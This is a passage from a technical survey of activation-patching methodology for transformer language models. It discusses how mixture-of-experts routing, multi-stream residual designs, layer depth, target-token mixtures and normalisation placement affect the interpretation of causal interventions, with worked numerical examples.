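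*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* tests whether the effect of successfully patching a layer's whole output comes from one expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts per layer, restoring the clean output of layer 44 at the final token raised the logit difference by an average of 0.90 over 128 held-out facts. The paper isolates an expert's contribution by subtracting the layer's output without that expert from its full output, without routing to a substitute. Restoring only expert 69's contribution raised the logit difference by 0.46, about half the effect of the whole layer and 0.40 more than the average for the other active experts. Using the same expert's contribution from an unrelated fact had almost no effect (−0.03).

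In Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of 8 experts per layer, restoring the whole output of layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.46. The most promising single expert contributed 0.10, less than the other experts that ran. Together, the two chosen experts outperformed randomly sampled pairs by an average of 0.30. Researchers making claims about Mixtral should therefore name the pair, while those making claims about Qwen3 can name one expert if they don't give it sole credit. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute this contrast to the number of experts. The experiments also kept routing fixed, so they did not test what happens when an expert is missing and the router picks another.

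Later routers also read the patched residual stream. As *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) points out, changing one expert can therefore change which functions later layers compute. Suppose a later router runs only its top expert and scores expert A at 2.0 and B at 1.9. A patch that raises B's score by 0.2 replaces A with B. A gradient calculated while A was running contains no information about B's output, so attribution patching would miss the effect of the switch. The paper estimates this effect separately.

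### Several residual streams

Some newer models do not have a single residual stream. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, compare several such designs, and note that frontier models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 are adopting related ones. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied indirect object identification.)

One design, called hyper-connections, keeps $m$ parallel streams at each position. With the streams as the columns of a matrix $H$, each attention or MLP block updates them as

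$$H_l = H_{l-1} A_l + F_l(\text{LN}(H_{l-1}\alpha_l))\,\beta_l^\top$$

Here $\alpha_l$ determines the mixture of streams that block $F_l$ reads, $\beta_l$ distributes the block's output over the streams, and $A_l$ mixes the streams with one another. The models in DepthBench have four streams. Copying one stream from the source run leaves the other three in their target state, and the next block mixes the copied stream with them. Copying all four corresponds to an ordinary residual stream patch.

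Similar streams are not necessarily interchangeable, according to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), so patching only one of them to save effort may not be enough. The paper removed and restored individual streams and found that some duplicate each other, some complement each other, and some contribute unequally.

In the full version of another design, called attention residuals, each block reads a weighted average of the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks, with learned weights that depend on the input. Patching usually relies on a property of ordinary models that this design removes: everything later layers read at a position passes through its residual stream vector, so overwriting that vector replaces everything the model has computed there. With attention residuals, overwriting one block's input leaves the stored outputs unchanged, and the next block reads them again. To get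 the usual effect, the researcher has to replace the embedding and every stored output up to the chosen layer. If the next block weighted ten stored outputs equally, replacing only the latest would change a tenth of its input.

### Relative depth

Models also differ in how many layers they have. Researchers often compare them by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers:

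$$d = \frac{l}{L}$$

A layer's relative depth is its number divided by the model's total number of layers, so layer 14 of 28 and layer 24 of 48 both have a relative depth of 0.5. Niu and colleagues used relative depth to compare vision-language models with 28 and 36 language layers. In both models, patching the chart's legend stopped restoring the answer at an earlier relative depth than patching the bar's height or the axis scale did. This conclusion is fairly safe because it concerns the order in which the patches stopped working within each model.

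Conclusions about a particular fraction of a model's depth are less reliable, because two models may not have done the same computation by that point. Halfway through a 48-layer model, each token has passed through 24 layers, compared with 8 in a 16-layer model. A process that takes a fixed number of layers, such as combining the tokens of a split word, takes up a larger share of the shallower model.

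Wessel's results show that the same step can occur at very different depths in different models. The circuit has three stages: abstraction heads convert tokens into variables like A and B, induction heads predict the next variable, and retrieval heads find the token that corresponds to it. The table below gives the relative depth of the strongest head for each stage on prompts with ten examples, calculated from Wessel's rankings.

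| Model | Layers | Abstraction | Induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 26 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 36 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Llama's strongest retrieval head is at a relative depth of 0.53 and Qwen's strongest abstraction head is at 0.56, so comparing the two models at 0.55 would compare different stages of the task. The strongest head is only a rough marker, since each stage involves several heads in different layers. With a single example, Llama's strongest abstraction head was in the third layer.

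Patching at the same relative depth can also have different effects in models of different sizes. Velmurugan's patch halfway through the layers had a strong effect in the larger Llama model and hardly any in the smaller one. A researcher who tested only the midpoint might conclude that the smaller model lacks the mechanism, when it may have it in later layers. Testing every layer in both models and comparing how the effect changes with depth avoids this mistake.

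### Patching several layers together

Patching a single MLP often has little effect, so researchers sometimes patch a window of neighbouring layers at once. A window with a fixed number of layers covers a much larger share of a shallow model than of a deep one.

| Layers in the model | Share covered by five layers | Layers needed to cover 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 10% | 4.8 |
| 28 | 18% | 2.8 |
| 16 | 31% | 1.6 |

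In a 16-layer model, a five-layer window blurs the map so much that the early layers are hard to distinguish from the middle ones. The window also replaces nearly a third of the MLP outputs at that position, so a larger effect is unsurprising.

When models are divided into the same number of equal blocks, each block covers the same share of the layers, but the number of layers per block varies with the model's depth. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* splits the target model's layers into four blocks, which gives eight layers per block in Llama-3.1-8B. It also averages the source states over a block and inserts the average into every layer of that block. This suits the paper's purpose of training models to predict the result of a patch, but the average may not resemble the model's state at any one layer.

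In their factual recall experiment on GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of jointly restoring a window of neighbouring MLPs with the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the peak joint effect was 1.40 times the peak summed effect for windows of 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 layers and 1.59 times for 10. Across other metrics and corruption methods, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher.

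They offer two tentative explanations. One is that restoring a window of layers together keeps out corrupted information. Suppose layers 10 and 11 each add 1 to the logit difference in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If only layer 10 is restored, layer 11 may respond to the mismatch with the rest of the stream and subtract 0.5, for a total effect of 0.5. Restoring layer 11 alone gives 1, so the separate effects add up to 1.5. Restoring both gives 2, because layer 11's output is now fixed at its clean value. The other explanation is that the layers together do something that neither can do alone. If a later neuron responds only to inputs above 3, and each layer supplies 2, only restoring both layers activates it.

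The probability metric can also produce an excess without any interaction between the layers. Suppose two layers each add 2 to a logit difference of −4, and the two answers share all the probability. Restoring one layer raises the probability of the right answer from 0.02 to 0.12, and restoring both raises it to 0.50. The joint gain is about 2.4 times the sum of the separate gains, even though the layers' effects on the logit difference only add. This may account for part of the ratios above, but probably not all of them, because Zhang and Nanda report that the excess was typical across metrics.

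Patching layers jointly can also have a smaller effect than the sum of their individual effects. If either of two layers is enough to restore the answer, each has an effect of 1 alone, and the pair still has an effect of 1. A window's effect should therefore be attributed to the whole window rather than divided among its layers. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only when the individual effects are small. When comparing models, it makes sense to report results both for windows with the same number of layers and for windows that cover the same share of each model's layers.

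Windows of residual stream states work differently from windows of MLP outputs. If a researcher copies the state at one position after each of layers 10 to 14, the last copy overwrites everything the model computed at that position from the earlier copies. The earlier copies can affect the output only through other positions that read them in layers 11 to 14.

### Patches near the input and the output

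Patching the changed tokens in a very early layer is nearly the same as changing the prompt. With the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts, very little information about the old landmark has reached other positions after one or two layers, so the patch still restores almost the whole answer. Patching the final token in the last layers is nearly the same as replacing the output. Restoration at the final token starts at 0, because both prompts end in "in", and rises to 1 across the layers.

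High scores at these two ends are therefore expected in any working model and do not locate a mechanism. How the scores change between them varies. Niu and colleagues found that restoration was strongest at the legend in early layers, then became substantial at the prompt's words for the data series in middle layers and prominent at the final token in later layers. They point out that this sequence does not prove that information moves from one place to the next. To test whether it does, they restored the legend's states in an early layer and then, in a deeper layer, reset the states at the series words to their counterfactual values. The reset weakened the effect of the legend patch, while resets at control positions had much smaller effects.

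*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) studies a case in which only some of the relevant tokens differ. The prompts redefine a familiar word, for example by saying that "small" means "big", and later ask about it. A control prompt gives the same definition to a neutral word. The redefined word and its later mention differ between the prompts, but the target word "big" is the same token in both. Wang copied states from the control prompt at all three positions, in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Using a familiar word had weakened the preference for the new meaning, and copying states at the best layer restored between 92% and 106% of what was lost.

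Wang notes that patching the two changed words at early layers is nearly the same as swapping the words themselves. The state at "big" is more informative, because the patch can transfer only what that token's state has picked up from its context. When Wang replaced this state with the one from another item and kept the other two, recovery fell in every case tested.

The best layer also varied between models with the same number of layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it was layer 3, compared with layer 15 in the instruction-tuned version. In Gemma-2-2B it was layer 12, compared with layer 3 in the instruction-tuned version. Relative depth can't explain these differences. When recovery is close to complete across many layers, small fluctuations may decide which layer scores highest, so the best layer alone is a poor basis for comparing models.

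### How much later layers depend on each other

DepthBench tests whether additional layers do useful work. One of its measures removes layer $s$ and calculates how much the update made by a later layer $l$ changes:

$$C(s, l) = \frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the ordinary state and $\bar{h}$ is the state after removing layer $s$. If layer 20 normally adds (1, 0) but adds (0.8, 0.3) when layer 15 is missing, the score is 0.36. A second measure is the relative change in the model's prediction loss when two layers are swapped. For both measures, Wang and colleagues leave out the first quarter of the layers, which matter a great deal in almost every architecture.

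The table gives the share of layer pairs above the study's thresholds in 32-layer models. The pre-norm model uses the standard design, which normalises each block's input.

| Architecture | Causal score above 0.45 | Swap changes loss by more than 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | about 1% | about 8% |
| Hyper-connections | about 7% | about 35% |
| Full attention residuals | about 16% | about 46% |

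With nearly 300 pairs per model, 1% is about three pairs and 16% is more than 40. Most late layers in the pre-norm model therefore make small updates that depend only weakly on one another, and their order matters little. This suggests caution about claims such as "the model does this in layer 24, not layer 26". The exact layer is more likely to matter in a model with attention residuals.

The effect of adding layers also depended on the architecture. At about the same number of parameters, going from 16 to 32 layers raised the pre-norm model's loss slightly, from 2.759 to 2.782, but lowered the loss with full attention residuals from 2.751 to 2.718. The same fraction of total depth therefore corresponds to different amounts of useful computation in different architectures, even when the models have the same number of layers.

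All the models had about 400 million parameters and shared a basic Llama-like design, a tokeniser, a training set and a training budget of 8 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues tried several learning rates for each architecture and used the best one. Differences between these models are therefore much easier to attribute to the residual design than differences between released models, which usually vary in all these respects.

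The comparison between 16 and 32 layers doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the deeper models had to be narrower to stay the same size. The causal and swap scores come from the 400-million-parameter models. At 1.6 billion parameters, attention residuals still lowered the loss as depth increased, but hyper-connections no longer showed a clear gain. The threshold of 0.45 is also somewhat arbitrary.

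A layer's high causal score does not mean that the model's answer depends on that layer. Removing single later layers from the model with hyper-connections usually reduced its accuracy on science questions only modestly, much as in the pre-norm model. The score measures changes in internal updates on general text, so a patching experiment would still be needed to show which of those changes affect a particular behaviour.

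### When target tokens look like layer specialisation

Some studies damage the early or late layers of a model and compare the effect on two kinds of text, such as mathematics and prose. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that differences in the tokens the model must predict in each text can make damage to the early layers, but not the late layers, hurt mathematics more than prose. This pattern is therefore not enough to show that the early layers specialise in mathematics.

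They compared GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with solutions, with Wikipedia text from a dataset called Wikitext. They divided each model's layers into thirds and moved every state in the first or last third 20% of the way towards the average state at that layer and position. They then measured how much this reduced the model's accuracy, with $D$ as the reduction:

$$\text{interaction} = (D^{\text{early}}_{\text{maths}} - D^{\text{early}}_{\text{prose}}) - (D^{\text{late}}_{\text{maths}} - D^{\text{late}}_{\text{prose}})$$

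For example, if damaging early layers lowers the mathematics score by 10 points and the prose score by 8, and damaging late layers lowers them by 3 and 5, the interaction is 2 − (−2) = 4 points. A positive value looks like early-layer specialisation for mathematics.

The interaction was positive in all five models tested. But in GSM8K solutions, 8% to 10% of the tokens to be predicted were whitespace, compared with under 3% in Wikitext. In "The answer is 9", for example, the tokeniser can treat the space before the number as a separate token. Li and colleagues broke the result down by token type in three models.

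| Tokens included | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, as they occur in each text | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace only | +0.518 | +0.822 | +0.716 |
| All except whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |
| All, in Wikitext's proportions | −0.012 | −0.012 | +0.007 |

Whitespace was the only token type with a positive interaction, and the effect came from the late layers, not the early ones. Damaging the late layers made the models predict a space at 70% to 91% of positions in GSM8K, whatever the correct token was, so accuracy on whitespace rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. In the formula, this rise counts as strongly negative late damage on mathematics, which makes the interaction positive.

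The effect was largest in the study's main setting, where models predicted the token three places ahead instead of the next one, so its size does not carry over to ordinary next-token experiments. A smaller effect appeared for content words when models predicted the next token and were damaged in a different way. Li and colleagues traced it to how many of those words the undamaged model predicted correctly in each text, since damage can't reduce accuracy on tokens the model was already getting wrong.

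This problem is less likely to affect an activation patching experiment that scores one fixed pair of answers. It matters when a study averages over many positions, or compares a task with numerical answers to one whose answers are names. The mix of target tokens can also differ between tokenisers, even for the same text. In GSM8K, whitespace made up 8.1% of the targets for Qwen and 9.5% for Llama.

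Li and colleagues recommend reporting the mixture of target token types, calculating the layer effect separately for each type, and checking whether the overall effect keeps its sign when both texts have the same mixture. They also propose a check that rates the risk before the model is run, using only the tokeniser to compare the two texts' whitespace rates, average token lengths and mixtures of token types. The check correctly rated all the new pairs of texts that it scored, but there were only three, each tested in three models, and Li and colleagues had set the criteria for a correct rating after seeing the earlier results.

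## Allowing for normalisation

Even with well-matched prompts and the right component, a patch can change more than the vector it replaces. Transformers normalise the residual stream before using it, dividing each vector by a measure of its size. A patch that changes the length of a residual stream vector therefore also changes how strongly everything else in that vector counts.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

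The two common methods are LayerNorm and RMSNorm. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, LayerNorm computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_j - \mu)^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, skips the subtraction of the mean:

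$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2 + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma$$

Subtracting the mean, multiplying by $\gamma$ and adding $\beta$ cause little trouble because software can fold these steps into the neighbouring weights. It can't do this with the division, because the denominator depends on the whole vector.

Suppose normalisation divides a vector by its length, and the model's output is the first coordinate of the result. If the stream is (6, 8), its length is 10 and the output is 0.60. The table shows what happens when a researcher removes one of two heads that wrote to this stream.

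| What the removed head wrote | Remaining stream | New length | Output | Output if the length stayed at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (3, 8) | 8.54 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| (0.5, 6) | (5.5, 2) | 5.85 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

The head that wrote (3, 0) contributed 0.30 to the output, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.25, because normalisation then divides the remaining 3 by a smaller length. The head that wrote (0.5, 6) contributed 0.05, but removing it raises the output by 0.34, because most of what it wrote only lengthened the stream. An experimenter who saw only the output would conclude that this head works against the answer.

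A replacement can also lengthen the stream. If a patch replaces (3, 0) with (0, 3), the stream becomes (3, 11) and the output falls to 0.26, below the 0.30 expected at the old length.

### Self-repair through the scale

Removing a component from a language model often changes the output less than the component's own contribution would suggest. Researchers call this self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured it for individual attention heads and found that normalisation causes part of it.

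They define a head's direct effect (DE) as the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, calculated with the original scale and ignoring any influence on later components. They then replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text and compare the two changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

The replacement usually has a direct effect near zero, so for a head with a direct effect of 0.5, $\Delta DE$ is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

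For a head with no later attention or MLP block to respond to it, Rushing and Nanda derive the change exactly. With $S$ as the denominator of the final normalisation before the replacement and $S'$ as the denominator after it,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

In the example with (3, 0), $S/S'$ is 10 / 8.54 = 1.17. Multiplying by this ratio raises the existing output of 0.60 by 0.10 and increases the loss from 0.30 to 0.35. The total change is therefore −0.25, and self-repair is 0.05.

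Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many late-layer heads of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete on average and very noisy. For some heads, the direct effect hardly predicted how much the logit would change when the head was removed, and on some tokens the model did better without it.

They then looked at the scale itself, using the 2% of tokens on which one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M had the largest direct effect. The denominator shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, 99% when they used its average output, and all of them when they used zeros. They suggest that a head that strongly predicts the right token probably writes in much the same direction as other components, so removing its output shortens the stream, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to lengthen it again.

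The clearest case is another head in the same layer. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the final normalisation was the only step after this head that could compensate, but self-repair still occurred. When Rushing and Nanda set the head's output to zero, the correct logit sometimes rose even though the head's direct effect was positive, as happened with (0.5, 6) in the invented example.

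Rushing and Nanda estimate LayerNorm's overall share at about 30%, but they treat this figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. They measured the repair due to LayerNorm as a share of the head's direct effect, although they also describe it as a share of self-repair. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, 30% would be 0.15 under the first definition and 0.09 under the second. They also capped each token's share between 0% and 100% because the raw values were extreme, so the average could be 30% if LayerNorm repaired the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest.

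Small changes of scale can matter because they multiply the whole logit difference. Removing a last-layer head can shorten the stream by about 5%. In a clean run with a logit difference of 4, this raises the difference to about 4.2, which looks like repair. In a counterfactual run with a difference of −2, it lowers the difference to about −2.1, which makes the output look worse. These changes are about 3% and 2% of the gap of 6 between the two runs. They hardly affect a head with a normalised effect of 0.5, but they could change whether a weak head seems helpful or harmful.

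Much self-repair has other causes. Some MLP neurons normally cancel part of what a head writes, and cancel less when the head is gone. Other heads can also take over the missing head's role. The example in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is again indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers lowers a logit margin of 2.57 by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. To find backups, Gong and colleagues rank heads by how much more their removal matters once the name movers are gone.

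They tested whether rescaling could explain this ranking by holding LayerNorm's denominators fixed. With the ordinary denominators, the ranking already placed a random backup head above a random other head with probability 0.941. Fixing the denominators made the backups stand out more, so in this case rescaling had partly obscured a real change in what the heads do.

### Fixing the scale

To hold the scale constant, a researcher saves the denominators from the unpatched target run and reuses them in the patched run. Researchers call this "freezing LayerNorm". In the two-dimensional example, freezing gives the values in the last column of the table, where each removal lowers the output by exactly what that head contributed.

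An ordinary patch measures what the model would output if the component had behaved differently, including any effect through the normalisation scale. A patch at fixed scale measures the effect of the component's content while other components keep their original weight. A researcher needs the ordinary result to claim that the model relies on a head for its answer, but the fixed-scale result is better evidence that the head itself writes the answer.

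The researcher also has to choose which denominators to fix. Fixing only the last one leaves every attention and MLP block with a normally scaled input, whereas fixing all of them can put the model in a state it does not normally reach. For example, if the researcher fixed them all and removed (0.5, 6), the next block would receive a vector of length 0.59, although normalisation always gives it one of length 1 on ordinary prompts. Rushing and Nanda suggest fixing the scale to keep a model closer to its usual behaviour, but this works only if the patch changes the length moderately.

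*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) shows that holding the scale fixed can change a result in either direction. The paper studies models that combine ordinary attention with a linear form that needs less compute. It sets four unusually large coordinates to zero at the input of every ordinary attention layer, with and without the original denominator. The scores below are averages over four tasks.

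| Model size | Unaltered model | Deletion, denominator recalculated | Deletion, denominator fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | 28.9% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 47.1% | 28.9% | 22.3% |

Deleting large coordinates shrinks the denominator, which amplifies the remaining coordinates. Preventing this by fixing the scale helped the smaller model but hurt the larger one, although it raised the larger model's score on one of the four tasks. A researcher therefore can't assume that the ordinary result is always an overestimate, or always an underestimate, and correct for it. With the scale fixed, both models still scored well below their unaltered versions, so the deleted coordinates mattered for more than their effect on the denominator.

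Running a patch both ways and recording the ratio $S/S'$ usually takes little compute. If the ratio is close to 1 and the two results agree, normalisation is not a concern for that patch. If the results disagree, a paper should report both. Replacing an activation with zeros is the riskiest choice, because in Rushing and Nanda's measurements it usually changed the length of the stream most. Using an activation from a closely matched prompt will probably change the length less.

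### Normalisation before, after or around a block

Models also differ in where they normalise. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three placements. Below, $F$ is an attention or MLP block and $N$ is normalisation.

| Placement | Update | What doubling the block's output does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | $x_{l+1} = x_l + F(N(x_l))$ | Doubles what the block adds to the stream |
| Post-norm | $x_{l+1} = N(x_l + F(x_l))$ | Gives the block more weight relative to the existing stream |
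| Peri-norm | $x_{l+1} = x_l + N(F(N(x_l)))$ | Almost nothing before the output norm, but doubles the addition after it |

Llama 3 is a pre-norm model, so its residual stream is a plain sum of the blocks' outputs. Each block normalises a separate copy of the stream, which leaves a head's contribution to the stream unchanged until the final normalisation.

In a post-norm model, normalisation acts on the stream itself, so every later layer rescales earlier contributions. Suppose a stream of (6, 8) includes a head's contribution of (3, 0). Dividing by the stream's length of 10 makes the stream (0.6, 0.8) and the head's contribution (0.3, 0). The next block adds (0, 1), which makes the stream (0.6, 1.8) with length 1.90. Dividing again reduces the head's contribution to (0.16, 0), just over half its previous size, although no component responded to the head.

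Few current language models use post-norm, but the original transformer did, and so does the chess network Leela Chess Zero. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) wanted to know which move this network would choose at each layer. In a pre-norm model, they could have applied the final normalisation and the output weights directly to an intermediate state. In this post-norm model, they set the outputs of all later blocks to zero but kept the later normalisations, because the network's output layers were trained on states that had passed through them. They removed the learned biases of those normalisations for consistency. Removing a single block from a post-norm model also means keeping its normalisation, since deleting that too would be a second intervention.

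Peri-norm models normalise both what a block reads and what it writes. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 belong to this group, according to Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*. They also state the geometric fact that makes patching in these models different: with $\epsilon$ ignored, the output of LayerNorm always lies on a fixed ellipsoid, whose shape depends only on $\gamma$ and $\beta$. For any positive number $c$,

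$$N(c\,a) \approx N(a)$$

Dividing by length turns a block output of (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8), and does the same to (6, 8). So if a researcher doubles the block's output before the output norm and nothing happens, this doesn't show that the block is unimportant. Doubling the normalised vector would double what the block adds to the stream. Likewise, copying a block output from another prompt before the norm transfers only its direction. A paper on a peri-norm model therefore has to state whether a patch came before or after the output norm, because "We patched the attention output of layer 10" is incomplete.

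The output norm also makes each head's contribution depend on the other heads in its layer. If head A writes (3, 0) and head B writes (0, 4), their sum is (3, 4), and B contributes 0.8 to the second coordinate after normalisation. Removing A leaves (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1), so B now contributes 1.0 even though its output is the same. Wessel patches head outputs in Gemma 2-2B before such a norm, so the measured effects may include some rescaling of the other heads in the layer. This doesn't undermine the finding that those heads restored accuracy when patched together, but it would matter more for estimating each head's share of the effect.

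### The same vector in streams of different magnitude

Some interventions add a vector to the stream instead of replacing part of it, as Merrill and Srivastava did when they added a direction to reduce deception. The effect of the added vector depends on the length of the stream vector. Adding (10, 0) to a stream of (0, 100) gives a first coordinate of about 0.10 after division by length. Adding it to (0, 10,000) gives only 0.001, so the same vector barely changes the next block's input.

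Models differ enough in activation size for this to matter. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian et al., 2026) measured the largest absolute value of any single coordinate in 24 models from eight families, using the same 5,000 texts. Qwen3.5 models peaked in the hundreds or low thousands, while the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B peaked at 696,320. In 22 of the 24 models, the largest value was in the residual stream. Model size alone did not predict the peak. Qwen3-32B reached 35,328, but Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about as many parameters, reached 1,512.

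These figures are peaks of a single coordinate, not lengths of whole vectors, and a peak may occur at only a few tokens. They therefore don't show that every vector in Gemma 3 needs to be hundreds of times longer. But the gap isn't confined to a few extreme values. At the layer Chen and colleagues chose as representative of each model, the threshold for the top 1% of values was about 602 in Gemma 3 27B and 4 in Qwen3-8B.

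Normalisation placement is a poor guide to magnitude too. Kim and colleagues trained models with up to 3.2 billion parameters and found that the variance of the stream stayed roughly constant with post-norm, grew roughly linearly with depth under peri-norm, and grew exponentially under pre-norm. Kan and colleagues give a theoretical reason. In a peri-norm model with $D$ layers, the average absolute value in the final stream is at most its starting level plus

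$$2D(\gamma_{\max} + \beta_{\max})$$

where $\gamma_{\max}$ and $\beta_{\max}$ are the largest learned values in the output norms. For pre-norm models, their bound grows exponentially with depth. We might therefore expect peri-norm models to have small activations, yet the highest peak in the survey belongs to Gemma 3. The two results don't contradict each other, since the bound is linear in depth but can be very high if training makes $\gamma$ large. Whether this explains Gemma 3 is unknown, because Chen and colleagues measured magnitudes without testing their causes.

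Magnitude also varies by layer and position within a model. Chen and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS the largest values jump in the early or middle layers and then stay high, while in Qwen3.5 and Gemma they build up more gradually. In GPT-2 Medium, a single attention layer near the start lengthens the first token's vector from about 500 to 3,600, close to ten times the length at other positions. A vector added at every position therefore has much less effect at the first token.

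A more comparable measure of strength is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the residual stream at the same layer and position, measured on the experiment's prompts. Random control patches of matched length need the same measurement.

Copying a whole residual stream vector raises a related problem in pre-norm models. Suppose the source run has (12, 16) where the target run has (6, 8). The next block receives the same input either way, because both vectors have the same direction. If it then adds (4, 0), the original stream becomes (10, 8) and the patched one (16, 16), with outputs of 0.78 and 0.71. The patch therefore reduces the later block's influence on the output without changing that block's input.

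### Removing LayerNorm altogether

Another way to find out how much normalisation matters is to study a model without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the varying denominator with a constant $\bar{\sigma}$, the average over many tokens:

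$$\text{FakeLN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\bar{\sigma}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

This resembles fixing the scale in a patching experiment, except that one constant serves every prompt and position. Replacing all the normalisations at once irreparably damaged the models, so Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time, starting with those before the MLPs and ending with the one before the logits. They trained the model briefly after each replacement, with an extra term in the training objective that penalised differences in vector size across positions. The process took between 300 and 800 training steps.

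The table gives the increase in prediction loss over the better of two comparison models, the original and a version that kept LayerNorm and had the same amount of extra training. Losses on these texts range from about 2.4 to 3.1.

| Model | OpenWebText | The Pile, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | +0.067 | +0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | +0.025 | +0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.014 | +0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.025 | +0.025 |

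The filter removed sequences from the Pile, a collection of varied texts, if they contained tokens absent from OpenWebText, the dataset used for training when LayerNorm was removed. Without this filter, GPT-2 XL with LayerNorm removed had an average loss of 130 on the Pile, although its median loss was 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original model. The average was so high because the altered model was extremely overconfident on a few sequences.

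Removing LayerNorm made direct logit attribution exact. This common calculation estimates a component's effect by multiplying its output by the output weights at the saved scale. In the two-dimensional example, it gives 0.30 for the head that wrote (3, 0) and 0.05 for the one that wrote (0.5, 6), but actually removing the heads has effects of 0.25 and −0.34. Baroni and colleagues made the same comparison for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, measuring the effect of removal by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalising again. In the original model, the average error was 49% of the average effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). It was 58% in the model with extra training and zero in the model without LayerNorm.

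The zero follows from the definition, because the two calculations are identical when the denominator is constant. The 49% discrepancy shows how far a fixed-scale estimate can be from the real effect in an ordinary model when an output is removed completely. Replacing one activation with a similar one should give a smaller discrepancy, but the study did not test this.

The study also gives a reason to examine changes of scale rather than dismiss them as a nuisance. GPT-2 Medium has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which have large output weights but affect all logits about equally. Such a neuron can increase the norm of the residual stream, so that normalisation shrinks every logit and the model becomes less certain. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages changed the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. Because the neurons work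 by changing the scale, an analysis at fixed scale would miss almost all of their effect. The models without LayerNorm were also more confident than the originals, although Baroni and colleagues doubt that disabling these neurons explains all of the increase.

A model without LayerNorm is useful for checking whether a result depends on rescaling, but it differs from the original model. For example, its first token no longer has an unusually long vector. Baroni and colleagues say that its internals resemble the original's without matching them exactly, so a circuit found in one model still needs testing in the other.

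### Why attribution patching is inaccurate

Attribution patching replaces each patched run with a gradient estimate like the one used for Haklay and colleagues' edge scores. It multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the metric, here taken in the counterfactual run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every activation. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calculates that this would take about 30,000 times less compute than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

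Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. The estimates were good for the outputs of individual heads and of most layers, but bad for the first MLP and for whole residual stream vectors. He attributes the errors partly to LayerNorm. A linear estimate works best for small changes, and with normalisation the size of a change depends on how it compares with the rest of the stream, so replacing the entire stream is never a small change.

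The two-dimensional example shows how such errors arise. At (6, 8), the gradient of the output is (0.064, −0.048).

| Change to the stream | Estimated change in output | Real change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove (3, 0) | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| Remove (0.5, 6) | +0.26 | +0.34 |
| Replace the whole stream with (−8, 6) | −0.80 | −1.40 |

The estimate for (0.5, 6) has the right sign, unlike the one from the fixed-scale calculation, because the gradient includes the effect on the denominator. The estimate gets worse when the patch replaces everything. LayerNorm is therefore a plausible cause of the error, which implies that removing it should noticeably improve attribution patching.

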